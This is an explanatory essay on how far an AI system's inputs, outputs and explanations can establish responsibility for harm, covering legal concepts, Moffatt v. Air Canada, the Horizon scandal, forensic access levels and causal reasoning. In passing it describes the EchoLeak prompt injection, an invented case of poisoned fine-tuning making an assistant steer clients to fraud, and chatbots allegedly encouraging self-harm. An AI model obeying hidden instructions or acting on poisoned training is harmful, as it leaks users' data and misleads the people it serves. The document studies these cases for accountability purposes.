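# What an AI system's inputs, outputs and explanations show about who is responsible for harm

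## Responsibility, accountability and access: the basic terms

When an AI system contributes to harming someone, investigators often have little evidence beyond the system's inputs, its outputs and some account of why it produced them. The input-output record consists of the saved prompts or data and the answers or actions that the system returned. An explanation is a statement of why the system produced a given output, and it can come from a technical method, a person or the system itself. Law and philosophy matter as much as computer science in judging how far this evidence helps to decide who is responsible. Some of the disagreement arises because "responsible" has several meanings and people confuse them.

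In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to an emergency department with an aching jaw, nausea and unexplained tiredness. A nurse types her age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure into a triage tool, software that sorts patients by urgency. The tool puts her in category 4 of 5, meaning she can safely wait, and the nurse accepts the ranking. Three hours later the woman collapses. She has been having a heart attack, and survives with permanent damage. The hospital still has the nurse's entries, the category, and a line the tool displayed beside it: "Main factors: normal blood pressure, no chest pain."

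*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates of under-triage (ranking a patient as less urgent than they are) from 2% to 17.2%. None of the studies it covered reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI.

After the collapse, people will want to know different things:

- What did the nurse enter, and what did the tool return?
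- Would a higher category have spared the woman the damage?
- Why did the tool rank her so low, and was that a good reason?
- Did the software company, the hospital or the nurse do anything wrong?
- Who pays for her care and her lost wages?
- Who has to answer for it, and before whom?

Real patients differ in much the same way. *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*, a survey of the general population, asked people harmed by treatment in Britain's public health service what they wanted from the provider. They could pick several answers: 44.4% wanted care to put the harm right, 34.8% an explanation, 20.9% an investigation into the causes, 10.0% disciplinary action and 8.6% money. The survey was not about AI, but it suggests that someone who asks "who is responsible?" may not be looking for someone to blame or for money.

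The parties in such a case have standard names. The developer, here the software company, builds the model. The deployer, here the hospital, puts it into service. The user, here the nurse, operates it or talks to it. The victim, here the woman in the waiting room, suffers the harm, though she never used the system. One party can have more than one role, as when a company deploys a chatbot it built or a chatbot harms its user.

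### Cause, blame and compensation

Calling the tool "responsible" for the delay may mean only that it caused the delay, as a storm is responsible for a power cut. For this causal sense, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) requires only that an actor be a cause of the harm, not the sole or most important one. A cause is defined as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The low ranking, the nurse's acceptance of it and a crowded waiting room could make up such a set, in which case each would be a cause. The more familiar but-for test counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it.

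Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong and may be criticised for it. Causing harm is not enough to deserve blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but are probably not to blame for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's formula that blame is causation plus fault. Fault means falling short of the care one owed, given what one knew or should have known. Porter and colleagues divide the requirements into four: the actor caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen not to, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care for others.

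On that account, the triage tool cannot be to blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. Nor is it a legal person that a court could order to pay. It can be responsible only in the sense of being a cause or having a task. Any blame must fall on people or institutions, but it is hard to say which ones. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* points out that a bad result may depend on the model, the input data, the local workflow, the interface and the human oversight all at once.

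Liability here means a legal obligation to compensate, though lawyers also speak of criminal liability, which leads to punishment. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the woman would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Other rules make employers pay for an employee's wrong, and manufacturers for a defective product, even when they are not at fault. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore treats "who is to blame?" and "who must compensate?" as separate questions that call for different information.

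"Responsible" can also describe a job or duty, as in "The nurse is responsible for triage," and this use causes a lot of confusion. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a study of AI-assisted triage, uses the word this way when it notes that nurses keep responsibility for the final decision. Having a duty does not settle whether that person is to blame for a particular harm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a case in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, but it remained unclear who was responsible for twelve missed diagnoses.

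### Being answerable to someone

Accountability in the strict sense concerns who must answer and before whom. Much of the AI literature borrows its definition from public administration, where Bovens published it in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European governance. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

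A forum is any person or body with the standing to receive the account. Bovens lists elected representatives, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the public with its interest groups, and warns that they want different information and apply different criteria. So the nurse could satisfy a professional tribunal while the hospital fails an inspection over the events of the same afternoon.

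Two features of the definition matter for AI. First, transparency does not amount to accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. If the software company published its error rates on a website, it would be transparent without having to answer to anyone. Second, the definition includes the possibility of consequences. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens thinks that without possible consequences the actor is merely providing information. The consequences need not be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose penalties but still get people redress.

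Writers on AI have mostly kept this structure and argued about what to put in it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, hold that the conduct to be accounted for extends well beyond the model's behaviour, from commissioning the system, through choosing training data and testing, to the effects of each decision and any later investigation. Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from the definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They add that being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but an institution may also have to answer because of its position or wealth. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, warns against using accountability as a synonym for transparency, explainability or responsibility, which suggests that people still use it that way.

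In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) separate two parts of Bovens's definition, giving an explanation and facing the consequences. These can fall to different parties. The nurse may have to give evidence in court, while the hospital has the legal duty to the patient and pays. Typically, more people owe an explanation than face consequences. In their view, the machine itself explains nothing, and "explainable AI" is shorthand for techniques that help people explain a machine's processes or outputs.

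The same paper uses a medical example to distinguish kinds of explanation. A description reports what happened, such as that the system recommended insulin. A causal explanation connects an event with its effect, such as that the insulin lowered the patient's glucose. A normative explanation gives reasons why the decision was right, such as that simpler treatments had failed and insulin was likely to preserve life. Explainable-AI techniques can describe which inputs had the most weight and can approximate the causal process inside the model, but the normative reasons have to come from the people who developed or used the system. The kind of explanation a forum needs depends on what it is deciding. Judging moral blame mainly requires a normative explanation, whereas some legal claims require only a description of the defendant's relation to the harm.

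### What counts as an input, an output and an explanation

The terms are easy to apply to a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories. The triage tool's inputs are the fields the nurse filled in. Its output is the category, perhaps with a probability. The explanation is the line about blood pressure and chest pain, which may well come from a separate method that estimates how much each field contributed to the output.

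A chatbot's input includes the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company behind the chatbot attaches to every conversation. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, though nothing the users had typed accounted for this (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). The output is the chatbot's text. An explanation may be what the chatbot writes when someone asks it why, or it may be the reasoning trace (also "chain of thought"), the working that many models write out before they answer. Either may be plausible without being faithful, that is, without naming what actually drove the output.

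The terms "input" and "output" are harder to apply to an agent, which is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An agent keeps receiving inputs while it works, such as web pages, emails, error messages and the result of each tool call. Its outputs include actions, such as a purchase or a change to someone's computer, as well as words. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, passes these inputs and outputs between the model and its tools, and each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

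An input can therefore come from someone who is neither the user nor the deployer. EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Ezell and colleagues use as a case study, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. A complete record of such an event would include the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the scaffolding logs, but actual logs may hold less. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines activity logs as records of "certain" inputs and outputs, and notes that the deployer and the provider of a tool could each keep separate logs, which may be useful for different purposes.

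### Three levels of access

How much of this an investigator can see depends on their access to the system. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the weakest form of access to a trained model, and the minimum that an auditor should have. The term covers both an auditor, who can usually send the system new inputs and see the outputs, and the woman's lawyer, who may have only the saved record of one afternoon.

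Grey-box access adds the logs and settings of the deployed system, such as the version of the tool that was running, the threshold the hospital had set between categories, and the contents of a chatbot's system prompt. White-box access adds the model's training data and internals. The internals include the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while processing a particular input.

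Usage varies, so readers of an audit report should check what these terms cover. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "grey-box" for a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it picks its words. They use "white-box" for full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. They put training data, documentation, source code and deployment details in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access. That division suits an auditor who wants to know what a model might do in general. After a particular harm, investigators often want the logs and settings long before they want the weights, which is a reason to give logs and settings their own level.

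### The argument under test

With these terms in place, one can state the view that inputs, outputs and explanations are enough:

1. To hold someone responsible for a harm involving an AI system, one must know what the system did, whether that caused the harm, and why the system did it.
2. Inputs, outputs and explanations show all three.
3. Nothing more is needed.

If that is right, an investigator who has the nurse's entries, the category and the line about blood pressure can work out who is responsible for the woman's injury.

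Parts of this argument turn up separately in the literature. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contains a version of the first premise. When people do harm, understanding why they acted is essential for judging how culpable they are, and by analogy, understanding why an AI system acted is crucial for determining liability. A cousin of the third premise appeared in 2021, when Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act. As Casper and colleagues report, Google maintained that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as its example. (They call the claim unsubstantiated, and it concerned performance, not responsibility.)

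In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) take the boldest recent position on explanations. They treat a model's written reasons as an "account" in Bovens's sense, even if the model composed them after the fact, because a forum judges what an actor offers it and cannot observe the actor's inner processes. They present the AI system as a stand-in for the real actor for auditing, and do not suggest that it bears blame. They also want to trace its reasons back to the training data, so they are not committed to the third premise.

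The argument needs the third premise because the first two establish only that the evidence supplies some of the things one must know. A person could accept both and still think one must know more. The phrase "hold someone responsible" is also ambiguous. It could mean blaming them, making them pay compensation, or calling them before a forum, and the argument might work for one of these meanings and fail for another.

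The opposite claim is that an opaque model, one whose workings people cannot follow, makes accountability impossible. The argument is that nobody can be accountable for what a system did unless someone can find out why it did it, and with an opaque model nobody can. *Towards Responsible AI* makes a milder claim, that opacity leaves it unclear whether a failure came from a design flaw, biased training data, an unforeseen interaction or a user's misuse. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, says that organisations that deploy AI routinely use opacity to resist scrutiny, saying that the system is too complex or that its workings are proprietary, and that sometimes this is true.

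Complexity and secrecy are different obstacles, though, and Cobbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of opacity. Intrinsic opacity comes from the mismatch between a model's mathematics and human reasoning. Intentional opacity is concealment for commercial reasons. Unwitting opacity arises when the people who built or ran the system never thought to record what a reviewer would later need. Only intrinsic opacity is a property of the model, and the claim of impossibility, taken strictly, is about that kind.

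The two opposing positions both assume that holding someone responsible requires knowing why the system produced its output. The optimist thinks an explanation supplies that knowledge, while the pessimist thinks nothing can supply it for an opaque model.

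## What the record of inputs and outputs proves by itself

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for wrong advice from its chatbot without ever learning how the chatbot worked. The case suggests that responsibility need not wait until somebody can explain the system's output.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded claims made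 after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36, sent in the form on 17 November, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline, which would not refund the difference.

Moffatt's main evidence was a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal used a general one-sentence definition. The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which did not require any facts about how the chatbot worked internally. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

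The undisputed screenshot helped the customer's case, as did an airline representative's email admitting that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". More importantly, the wrong was the false statement itself. The customer read it on the company's own website, whether a language model made up the 90-day rule or a programmer typed it into a script, and the tribunal held that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

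The finding of carelessness has the least evidence behind it. In its reasons, the tribunal did not mention how the airline had tested the chatbot. It started from the airline's failure to explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, and why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. A defendant with test records might have made this a harder case to decide. On the size of the loss, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, meaning it assumed that the airline had withheld evidence because it would not have helped the airline's case. The tribunal therefore accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for each discounted fare, before taxes and charges, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

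Besides the screenshot, Moffatt had the emails, the ticket prices and an account of a phone call with the airline, so the screenshot did not win the case alone. The case was also small, and Business Law Today concedes that it was "not a court decision". The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude.

### When the output has to be true

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer can prove that the chatbot gave the answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true. Moffatt's claim depended on the chatbot's answer being false. In the Post Office Horizon scandal, British prosecutors relied on computer output being true, and hundreds of people were wrongly convicted.

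When Horizon, the accounting software in Post Office branches, showed money missing, prosecutors used its figures as evidence against the subpostmasters who ran the branches. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The software was faulty, and in May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions.

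The law had made the figures hard to attack. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change this, summarises the rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The burden used to be reversed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was not evidence of any fact in it unless someone showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, recommended repealing section 69, and the presumption replaced it in 2000.

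To rebut the presumption, a defendant need only show that the software *may* not have been working correctly, and whoever relies on the output must then prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have the evidence to show this without access to the computer system. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held the records of known errors in that system. In *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Parallel Parliament's transcript of a House of Lords sitting on 10 March, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system behind the evidence.

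This problem gets worse over time. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Beamish told the same sitting that the Post Office had no information about the system when the Capture cases first came to light. Campaigners and people who came forward had to piece the details together. The first Capture conviction was only just reaching the Court of Appeal when he spoke, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

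Reform has been slow and, so far, modest. An amendment in the March debate would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if it was unchallenged, could not reasonably be challenged, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Its sponsor withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, said a meeting with the minister had given him the impression that she preferred to change the rules of court. He also relayed a letter from her describing stricter rules abroad, including France's requirement that digital evidence be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany's that systems meet formal test protocols. According to Parallel Parliament's record, Arbuthnot said of these countries that "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt".

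The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish a computer's correct working in every case with computer output in evidence, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). The worry is fair, since computer evidence is used in cases ranging from fraud to driving offences. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* places these changes in the part of the rules on hearsay and describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admissibility, which falls well short of abolishing the presumption. The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay part.

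A proposed US federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony. The National Law Review's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence* (2025) explains that whoever offered an AI output would have to show that it came from sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends taking no action for now and studying a revised text further.

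The Ministry of Justice wants any reform in England and Wales to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages between people. In a chatbot transcript, the user's messages are captured and the chatbot's replies are generated. For a claim like Moffatt's, the whole transcript can be treated much like a text message, because all that matters is which words appeared on the screen. A prosecutor who offered the chatbot's statement as proof of some fact about the world would be relying on the software to be correct, as prosecutors did with Horizon. In the triage case, "category 4" on the hospital's screen proves that the tool ranked the woman as able to wait, but not that she was able to.

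Even modest use of the record depends on someone having kept it properly, and record-keeping software can fail. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts service's IT that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

### What a full record contains

Moffatt's screenshot showed one reply. A full record of the exchange would include much more, and each missing part leaves a question unanswered.

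| Part of the record | What it contains | What remains uncertain without it |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt and earlier conversation | Everything the user typed, in order | Whether the user asked for the harmful reply or steered the system towards it |
| System prompt | The deployer's standing instructions | Whether the deployer's own instructions led to the reply |
| Retrieved documents | Text that the software fetched and passed to the model | Whether the model made up a false statement or copied it |
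| Tool calls and results | What an agent tried to do, and what came back | Whether the agent did what it reported doing |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks each word from the model's probabilities | How likely the reply was, and whether a rerun should repeat it |
| Model version | Which model answered, with which configuration | Whether the model available today is the one that answered |

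A bare transcript usually has the first row and the reply, and sometimes, as with a cropped screenshot, only the reply.

Whether the gaps in the record matter depends on who is in dispute. The screenshot does not show whether Air Canada's chatbot had fetched an out-of-date policy, followed a bad instruction or invented the 90-day rule. The cause made no difference to Moffatt's claim against the airline. It would matter if the airline had bought the chatbot from another company and wanted that company to cover the loss. The airline would probably be responsible for an out-of-date policy page, and the supplier might be responsible for an invented rule, but the screenshot would be the same in both cases.

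The record of a simple classifier can have gaps of this kind too. The hospital has what the nurse typed, but the model may have received something else. If the nurse left a field blank, ordinary code between the form and the model might have filled in an average value. Her entries, though accurate, would then mislead anyone who used them to work out what the model processed.

### One incident, three investigators

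In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) compare what investigators with different levels of access could establish about the same incident. They invent a financial advisory firm that uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of documents, the customers' history and a transaction tool guarded by policy checks. Over several weeks, the assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

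Several things could have caused this. Somebody might have poisoned the fine-tuning data, the extra examples used to adapt the model. The document store might contain a corrupted entry, or the assistant might have read something with hidden instructions in it. The provider might have updated the model, or the authorisation of transactions might have a weakness. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want investigators to keep open the possibility that there was no attack and the model produced a harmful output while working as built.

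The regulator has black-box access. It starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over, and it can build a surrogate, an imitation of the assistant, to study its behavior. With this evidence, the regulator can establish a pattern of harmful advice but not whether the cause was in the model or its inputs, so it has low confidence in its conclusion about the cause. It later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

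The firm has grey-box access, which means it can see prompts, logs, documents, tool calls and policy checks. It finds that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings count as medium confidence. The provider has white-box access, so it can estimate which training examples influenced an output. It links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence.

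The scenario is useful, but its confidence grades need careful reading. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the incident, so they chose both its cause and which investigator would find it. They also warn that the provider's methods are often approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The provider, which reaches high confidence, also supplied the poisoned model. It therefore has reason to prefer some findings to others, and nobody else in the scenario can check its work.

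The firm's final report also gives low confidence to "the externally observed behaviour" because the model has since changed. That seems to confuse what the assistant did with why it did it and whether it would do it again. The update casts doubt on the last two, but if clients saved their conversations, the fact that the assistant recommended the fraudulent product may be the most certain thing in the file. A client suing over bad advice might need only the saved conversation, as Moffatt did.

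All this comes from a position paper by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard". Nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

### The order in which evidence disappears

Digital investigators traditionally collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's memory and working towards its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, from the quickest to vanish to the most stable:

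1. Memory on the AI chips, which holds the model's internal values while it computes. The next request may overwrite it.
2. The assembled context, meaning everything the model received for that request, including the system prompt and fetched documents. If the software does not save it, it is usually gone when the request ends.
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit. Investigators can recover these only if a capture tool was already running.
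4. The working memory of the server and of the agent software.
5. Logs of requests and responses, if anyone turned logging on.
6. The document store, which survives but keeps changing.
7. Saved traces of an agent's actions, and the agent's accumulated memory.
8. The model's weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

The weights and training data last longest and can often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer. The most fleeting evidence is available only if someone arranged to capture it before anything went wrong. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain.

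The best evidence depends on the cause of the harm. Training data is the best place to look for poisoning. For an attack like EchoLeak, where an email carried hidden instructions, the best evidence is the assembled context that included the email. The deployer could easily have saved that context, but nobody can recover it later if it wasn't saved. For many incidents, the deployer's decision about logging therefore probably matters more than the secrecy of the weights. Laws that require logging, such as the EU's AI Act, govern that decision.

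### Why a replay can fail

An investigator with a thin record can enter the same input again and compare the outputs. This is a sensible test for the triage tool, because a classifier of that kind normally gives the same answer to the same inputs. If the hospital enters the woman's details again and gets category 2, something has changed since the first run.

Chatbots are harder to replay because most of their answers depend partly on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A different draw early on can change the rest of the reply. The sampling settings control how strongly the draws favor likely words. Besides copying these settings, an investigator needs the same model version, document store and tools, and the service must route the request to the same model.

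Suppose everything else is identical, and a chatbot gives a certain harmful reply to a certain message 2% of the time. Each replay then has a 98% chance of missing it. If the replays are independent, the chance that 50 of them all miss it is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

An investigator who ran 50 replays and saw nothing would have had a 36% chance of that result even though the fault was real. To have a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, the investigator needs a number of replays *n* for which 0.98^*n* is no more than 0.05. That gives

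*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 replays. For a reply that comes up once in a thousand times, the same calculation gives 2,995.

A test that produces no harmful replies rules out little. If fifty replays produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence. A service that received such a message 10,000 times a day could be giving the harmful reply to hundreds of people daily, and a short test might well miss it.

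A successful replay shows that the system can produce the reply, which helps if the company insists that this is impossible. Proving that the system did produce it on the day in question requires the original record.

Kentucky's attorney general had sued Character.AI, whose users chat with AI personas, alleging that in 2025 its chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. In October 2026 a reporter tried to reproduce the behaviour for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) and could not. By then the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for intervening in a crisis, so the reporter was testing a changed service. Even if nothing had changed, a few attempts would have been weak evidence about rare replies. For one of its examples, the complaint has better evidence than a later test, because a user emailed the chatbot's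 replies to the company's help centre in March 2025.

### Finding out which model answered

The arithmetic above assumes that the model being tested is the one that gave the original answer. The investigator often cannot know this, because a provider may update or retire a model without telling anyone, and the version name in an old log may be only a label the provider reported.

Statistics can help an investigator check whether a provider's service runs the model the provider names, if the investigator has a reference copy of that model, perhaps because its developer has published the weights. The investigator picks a question to which the model sometimes answers yes and sometimes no, puts it to both the reference copy and the service many times, and compares the counts. In an invented example, the reference copy answers yes 30 times out of 50 and the service 22 times out of 50. This proves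 very little, because two batches from the same model would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time. If the proportions stayed the same over 400 questions each, the counts would be 240 and 176, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. A real test would apply the same logic to many different prompts and compare whole replies.

A gap like that shows that the two systems behave differently. It does not prove that the provider swapped the model, since a hidden system prompt or a different sampling setting could also shift the counts. A match would be reassuring only about the day of the test. To learn about the day of the harm, the investigator needs replies saved at about that time. A deployer could collect them by sending the service a fixed set of questions every week and keeping the answers. If the provider never releases the weights, the investigator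 may have no reference copy to test against.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun think investigators lack version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving context that produced it. Without it, black-box findings depend on the assumption that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm, and the investigator usually cannot check this.

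A provider could build such a link with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different string. The provider could hash the weights, the settings and the assembled context, attach the hashes and the time to each reply, and sign the result cryptographically. In a later dispute, an expert with access to the provider's archive could recompute the hashes and check them against the signed ones. The provider would have to keep its weights but would not have to publish them.

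A signature proves who signed, but a dishonest provider could sign the hash of a model it was not running. Guarding against that would take attestation by something outside the provider's control, such as hardware that measures which software is loaded. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that the AI Act points towards a need for attestation but does not yet define it as a mechanism. Attestation would help an investigator replay the right system, but its replies would still vary by chance. Even with exactly the right version and context, the investigator would need 149 replays to be reasonably sure of seeing a reply that the system gives 2% of the time.

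## Whether the output caused the harm

An investigator who has the right version of a system and enough replays knows what the system does. To show that it caused an injury, the investigator must also establish two links. The first is between the input and the output, which means finding which of the nurse's entries led the triage tool to assign category 4. The second is between the output and the harm, which means finding whether the woman would have escaped permanent damage if the tool had assigned category 2.

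In an afternoon, the hospital can test how the tool's output depends on its input by running it on altered copies of her details. But neither these tests nor a full understanding of the model's weights would show whether a higher category would have prevented the harm. That depends on when her artery closed, how long category 2 patients waited that day and how much difference earlier treatment makes. Cardiologists and waiting-room records can help answer those questions.

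### From input to output

The simplest way to test whether an input caused an output is the but-for test, in which an investigator changes that input, keeps the others the same, and checks whether the output changes. The test works well unless the output has more than one sufficient cause.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a loan to anyone whose income is under 30,000 or whose debt is over 10,000. It refuses an applicant with an income of 25,000 and a debt of 15,000, and an investigator tries some changes.

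| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (actual) | 15 (actual) | Refuse |
| 35 | 15 (actual) | Refuse |
| 25 (actual) | 5 | Refuse |
| 35 | 5 | Approve |

Neither raising the income alone nor cutting the debt alone reverses the refusal. Applied strictly, the but-for test implies that neither the low income nor the high debt caused the refusal, although the software used no other information. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Many courts make an exception to the but-for test and count both fires as causes.

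Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) offers a more general solution. On their account, a factor can be a cause even if changing it alone would have made no difference, as long as changing it would make a difference under some contingency, meaning some altered setting of the other factors. They add conditions to avoid counting too many things as causes. The factor and the outcome must both have occurred, the outcome must still follow if the factor keeps its actual value under the contingency, and the cause must contain no unnecessary parts.

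In the loan case, with the debt set to 5, the software refuses at an income of 25 and approves at 35, so the low income was a cause. With the income set to 35, the same comparison shows that the high debt was also a cause.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which allows a contingency only to hold other factors at their actual values. The debt must then stay at 15, where changing the income makes no difference. The cause is therefore the combination of low income and high debt, and each is only part of a cause. This may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix, since fixing only one of them won't get them the loan. Running the software again can't show which definition is right, because both are consistent with every row of the table.

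Hana Chockler and Halpern put a number on such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor in question. For the low income, one other change is needed (cutting the debt), so *k* = 1 and the degree is 1/2. The high debt also gets 1/2. If the debt had been 5 all along, the refusal would have depended on income as things stood, giving *k* = 0 and a degree of 1.

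Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. In one of their examples, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, and the eleven degrees add up to 11/6. A court therefore could not use these numbers directly as shares of compensation. They also measure only causal responsibility. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what the person believed when they acted.

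Testing a real model this way involves choices that the loan example does not show. The investigator must choose the new value for an input, and a learned model may react differently to an income of 31 than to an income of 300. Some inputs also depend on others. If the software computes a ratio of debt to income, an investigator who changes the income but not the ratio is testing an applicant who could not exist. An accurate input can also be a cause. If the triage tool chooses category 2 once somebody replaces "no chest pain" with "chest pain", then the nurse's original entry helped to cause the low ranking, even though it was accurate. The problem would lie in how much weight the tool gave that entry.

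A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so the investigator compares how often a harmful reply appears under different conditions. Suppose it appears in 6% of runs with the deployer's system prompt and in 1% of runs after the investigator removes one sentence from the prompt. With enough runs, this difference shows that the sentence makes the reply more likely, but not that it caused the particular reply one user received, since the reply sometimes appears without the sentence. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with individual patients, and their way of handling it also applies to the link between output and harm.

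### From output to harm

Nobody can rerun the patient. The usual substitute is to compare groups of people. Suppose a certain kind of harm strikes 12 in every 10,000 people who received a chatbot's output and 8 in every 10,000 who did not. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 8 of the 12 would have suffered the harm anyway, and the output accounts for the other 4. The share attributable to the output is

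(12 − 8) / 12 = 1/3

If one of the 12 is picked at random, the probability that the output caused the harm is therefore one in three. A civil court that asks whether causation is more likely than not needs a probability above one half, so a claim with no other evidence of causation would fail. To meet that standard with this kind of evidence, the claimant would have to show that the output more than doubled the risk. Some American courts have used a doubling of risk as a rule of thumb.

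The fraction is reliable only if its assumptions hold, most obviously that the groups were otherwise alike. People who confide in a chatbot late at night may already have been lonelier or more ill, in which case some of the four extra cases would have happened without the chatbot.

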